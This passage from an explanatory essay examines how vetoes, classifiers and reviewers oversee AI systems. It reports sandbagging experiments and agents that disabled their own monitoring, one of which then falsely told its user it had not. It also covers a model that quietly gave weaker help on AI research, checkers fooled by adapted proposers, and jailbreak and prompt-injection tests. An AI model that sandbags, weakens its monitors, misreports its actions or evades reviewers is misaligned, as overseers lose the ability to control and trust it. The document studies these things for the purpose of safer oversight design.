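When the proposer adapts, a fallible overseer's measured error rate can stop being accurate. In the import-duty example, the assistant was right in 10 per cent of drafts, and redrawing raised that to 67 per cent of released answers. If training then changes the assistant's wrong answers so that all of them pass the checker, only 9 per cent of released answers will be right. That is slightly fewer than with no checker, when the assistant would still be right 10 per cent of the time. The checker applies the same standards as before, but its false approval rate has risen from 5 to 100 per cent because the assistant now makes different mistakes.

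This is an extreme case, and the o3 experiment doesn't show that any model behaves this way towards a checker at release. But it suggests that an operator should remeasure the false approval rate whenever the proposer has trained on the checker's verdicts.

### Models that hold back

A proposer can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, making some of them perform below their real ability under certain conditions. A second team could study the models' outputs, examine their internals or train them further, but it couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones. The first team caused the underperformance deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often models sandbag on their own.

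If a model never writes its best answer while someone is checking, an overseer can't get that answer by vetoing drafts and requesting more. A log of rejected drafts looks the same whether the model is withholding the answer or the answer is difficult for the model, but only in the second case will more drafts eventually produce it.

Committing to a high standard helps only if the overseer knows that a better answer is possible and the proposer prefers giving that answer to the fallback. Without that knowledge, the overseer can't tell where to set the standard. If the fallback is that a person does the work, a model that avoids the task prefers the fallback, like the agent whose fallback was already 1,400 pairs. An overseer that can't commit will often accept a mediocre answer because it is better than none.

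Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, whereas changing the prompt was unreliable. Someone else has to supply the demonstration, so this is closer to rewriting an output than to vetoing it. The training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was holding back. That may not matter to an operator who only wants better performance.

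### Where the bargaining model fits AI badly

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its assumption that the proposer has stable preferences and works out which offers will pass suits AI systems even less. The shop's email assistant has no evident stake in whether a customer gets its draft or the stock reply, and its drafts don't change when the checker gets stricter unless someone retrains it or tells it about the checker. For such a system, the results on random draws are the better guide.

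Even when a language model has an explicit goal and full information, it may bargain poorly. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups, each with instructions to get the most for its own group. One copy proposed a plan from a list of four, and any of the three could veto it, which left the groups with a fallback. Two of the four plans were better than the fallback for every group. In one game, the proposer offered a plan worth 77 points to its own group, under which another group would lose 9 points. That group vetoed it, and the proposer's group got the fallback of 41 points. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57 points to its own group that also left both other groups better off.

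Under the agenda-setter model, a proposer should never make an offer that is bound to be vetoed. In the final experiment, 83 of the proposer's 120 offers would have harmed one group, and that group vetoed every one. The other 37 helped everyone, and all of them passed. The groups made no mistakes with their vetoes, but they couldn't use them to introduce a better plan. The group at risk had asked for one in every game. When the proposer saw only a reminder that it needed three votes, 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that was good for everyone. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of 60 did, about as many as if it had chosen plans at random.

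The agenda setter also has a monopoly on proposals, which an AI system doesn't have to have. If the manager also asked for a proposal from an agent whose ideal was −10, each agent would have a reason to offer something slightly closer to 0 than the other, until both offered 0. A second copy of the original agent wouldn't help, because both copies prefer 4 to anything the manager would like better, so neither has a reason to propose something closer to 0.

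In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it. An operator has more freedom than the model's voters and can choose the fallback, replace the proposer or retrain it. But an agent that acts over many steps can also change the fallback, even unintentionally. If the agent cancels the standing order before the manager sees its proposal, a veto leaves the shop with no boots, so the manager would approve an order of up to 2,000 pairs.

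## What vetoes have done in deployed systems

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter that worked much like the shop's checker. The filter, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), was meant to veto any story continuation in which somebody got hurt. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The filter, a classifier with 304 million parameters, then scored the new sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to add an injury. If the score was too high, the system rejected the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

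The researchers set the threshold at about 0.002, so the classifier rejected anything it scored as even slightly likely to contain an injury. They tested it on 100,033 examples, of which human labellers had marked 2,447 as injurious. The final version approved two of the 2,447 and rejected 24.5 per cent of the harmless examples. By the odds formula for fallible checkers, approval multiplied the odds that an example was harmless by over 900. About one approved example in 37,000 contained an injury, compared with one in 41 before filtering. Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be three or four times higher.

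Rejecting a quarter of the harmless continuations hardly affected quality. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. A story can continue in many ways, so the next harmless sentence is usually about as good as the rejected one. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to this and leave open whether other tasks allow such a strict threshold. The question about import duty wouldn't allow one, because it has only one right answer.

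The filter rejected about 25 per cent of random examples but 50 to 60 per cent of the proposals it checked during redrawing. Each released sentence therefore took 2 to 2.5 draws on average, rather than the 1.3 expected from a 25 per cent rejection rate. This is probably because some stories were likely to involve an injury however the model worded the next sentence, and those took many draws.

The team also paid people to write passages that described injuries but that the classifier would approve, then trained the classifier on those passages. Afterward, a contractor with a purpose-built tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. The error rate on ordinary stories didn't change, and the classifier still missed fewer than one injury in 1,000 there. An operator who expects deliberate attacks therefore learns little from the error rate on ordinary outputs.

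### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

*Jailbreaks* are prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model that would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's defence against them. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after every token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate crosses a threshold.

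Because the system stops instead of drawing another output, the veto can't amplify harm that the classifiers miss. But a user can ask again, so Anthropic measures protection by how much effort it takes to find a failure. It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

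That early version refused far more harmless requests than later ones. In Anthropic's automated tests, an improved version blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computation.

One participant seemed at first to have beaten the early version completely. This happened because of a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

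In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the defence needs. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. This took more computation, so they added a quick check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, the quick check is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation.

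| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious failures found | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Quick check, then a careful one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a careful check | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

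A serious failure here is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last three systems had too few serious failures to be ranked against each other. At the second system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.75 serious failures, and the fourth system had one. The reduction in computing is much clearer. If the first system added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final one adds less than 1 per cent.

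These vetoes make misuse harder but don't rule it out. No attack on the final version got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail the unguarded model gave. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the third system, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

The quick check can be oversensitive because it only refers cases and never refuses them. In the final version it referred about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal. The probe's mistakes also differ more from the careful classifier's than those of a second separate classifier would, so averaging their two scores helps more than averaging the scores of two similar classifiers.

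Even if a system refuses only one request in 2,000, most of the people it refuses are probably innocent. If one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the system catches every one, it still refuses 49 harmless requests for each attempt it stops.

### Changing the answer instead of refusing it

If a customer asks how to strip old wax off boots, and the assistant's draft is good except that it recommends a solvent that is dangerous to use indoors, a veto discards the whole answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method meant to avoid this. The model earns reward for helping, either directly or by offering a safe alternative, and loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It should therefore learn to give the cleaning advice and leave out the solvent.

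OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on *dual-use* requests, where the same information can serve good or bad purposes, and it was substantially more helpful. Its failures were also less severe, as one would expect from a penalty that grows with severity. If a checker wrongly approves a draft, the user gets all of it, including the worst parts. A model that has learned to leave out the worst parts may still do so when it misjudges a request.

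GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so OpenAI's controlled experiments, which also favoured the new training, are better evidence than the comparison between products. None of this evidence compares a veto with an overseer who edits, because the model itself learned what to write or refuse under both kinds of training. The results show that all-or-nothing refusal withholds useful material when part of an answer is safe, and that a developer can reduce this loss by changing the proposer. They don't show that the outside check is unnecessary, since training makes bad answers rarer but can't stop a particular one from going out. A model that often writes safe partial answers also gives a strict checker more to approve.

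*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a gentler change, keeping the decision to refuse but steering the model towards explaining the refusal and offering constructive alternatives.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The classifiers still only block requests, but a less capable model now answers the ones they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, which cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Professional work in fields such as virology still goes to that model.

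This makes a false alarm less costly, as the user gets a slightly worse answer and not a refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from a test of agents called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself. Where its safeguards diverted it to the weaker Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. The overall rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of tasks. If the system had simply refused those tasks, it would have passed only 19.3 per cent overall. (The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap of five points isn't a clean measure of what switching models costs.)

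Users may not notice when a system changes an answer, whereas they would notice a refusal. At launch, Fable 5 also gave less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic dropped this practice after an outcry from AI researchers. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company told Fortune (2026) that such requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off the switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

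### People who approve almost everything

Many coding agents ask permission before running commands on a user's computer, which gives the user a veto. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Careful users could also approve this many, because most commands are harmless and, as in the bargaining models, a veto that nobody uses can still restrain a proposer that anticipates it.

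To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) It gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, a program that approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it |
|---|---|---|
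| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the program caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the person adds almost nothing. People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the program missed, or about 5 per cent, so those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

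People also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a real user would, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its program does better. But the gap between the testers and the program is very large.

People use a veto when the question seems worth their attention. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but many give up their veto over individual commands. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users have either bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

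### Programs that approve actions

Claude Code's reviewer checks a risky action in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second pass reasons about it more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates for an earlier version, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

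| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says that switching to the program is arguably a step backwards for someone who now checks every action carefully.

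Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic found that showing the reviewer these explanations, along with the output of the agent's tools, made it worse at noticing when the agent overstepped.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where a person approved the actions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the automatic reviewer. Users chose which mode to work in, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

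OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its work with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, an area where the agent may act freely because its access is limited. The reviewer never sees these actions, so their safety depends on the sandbox's limits. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In tests on invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

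#### What agents do after a block

In both products, a blocked agent keeps working. The Codex reviewer returns its reasons with the denial, and OpenAI instructs the agent to find a "materially safer path" or ask the user. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do.

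Letting a session continue after a block matters because false alarms add up. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session with 200 reviewed harmless actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent. If every block ended the session, long jobs would often fail because of a false alarm.

#### How much of the safety comes from the veto?

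A low rate of harm with a reviewer in place may be due more to the agent than to the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. With the reviewer on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But the test can't show what the reviewer added, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer was only 0.09 per cent, or fewer than one success per 720 attempts.

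The reviewer's contribution is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with automatic review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figures may be out of date.

Reviewers also improve with testing. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with artificial cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On cases Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

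### Agents that weakened their monitoring

An overseer can also lose its veto because the agent interferes with it. In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents, while doing routine programming work, weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to leave the safeguards in place, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it hadn't. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

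OpenAI did not count the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents were too determined to finish the job, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The cause affects how much to trust these models, but it matters less for the design of a veto, because an agent that switches off its monitor leaves its later actions unwatched whether it did so deliberately or by misreading an instruction.

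The obvious remedy is to put the monitor where the agent can't change it, and OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable. If an agent needs access to monitoring settings for its work, an overseer can require approval for any change to them. Anthropic's reviewer does this by default, with blocking rules that cover disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. The false denial also shows that an overseer shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

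### When to block, ask a person or hand over the step

OpenAI also has a system that watches agents for signs of misaligned behaviour while they continue to work. *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may already be complete by the time this system identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. A delayed check therefore suits actions that somebody can reverse, such as edits to a file with a saved history. The overseer has to decide on a payment or a deletion before it happens. For this reason, OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

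After an overseer blocks an action, the agent can either be allowed to try again or be stopped. One block is weak evidence that an agent is untrustworthy. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is deliberately trying to do harm, and the reviewer blocks 83 per cent of its harmful actions and 0.4 per cent of other agents' harmless ones. A block then makes it about 200 times more likely that the agent is malicious, but the chance is still only one in 49. If the reviewer's errors were independent, three blocks in a row would raise the odds to about 900 to 1. They aren't independent, because a single misunderstanding can cause three false blocks. Three blocks are still a good reason for a person to look at what the agent is doing, and Claude Code follows roughly this rule.

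Retrying is riskier when a single success would be disastrous. If an agent proposed three harmful actions and the reviewer had a 17 per cent chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time. Stopping the agent at the first block is safer for such actions.

Asking a person helps only if the person pays attention. In OpenAI's illustration, a person is interrupted three times in 10,000 actions, compared with 720 times if they had to approve everything outside the sandbox, which should leave more time for each request. But fewer requests may not be enough, because the testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people judge better when they can see what an agent is trying to achieve, although users may also reject plans for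 reasons unrelated to safety.

The third option is to give the step to a system that the operator trusts more, as Anthropic does when it sends a biology question from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. If the trusted system writes its answer from the original request, any signal hidden in the first model's wording is discarded with the draft. However, the trusted system is usually less capable. When the first model is an agent, the trusted system must also take over while a good action is still possible, as the driving experiments showed. If the trusted system can't do the step, the operator has to give it to a person or leave it undone.

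These choices are hardest when the model may be hiding its aims. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer doesn't protect against such a model, which might make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Researchers in *AI control* study how to combine monitoring, human review and trusted models when the main model may be working against its developers.

In the shop, the right response would depend on what the checker had flagged. If it flagged an email, the shop could have a simpler assistant write the reply, since the customer needs an answer and a plainer one will do. The shop should hold a doubtful refund until a person has confirmed the account number, because nobody can recall the money once the bank has paid. If the assistant tried to alter the record of what the checker had rejected, the shop should shut the assistant down completely, because every later decision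 about whether to trust it depends on that record.
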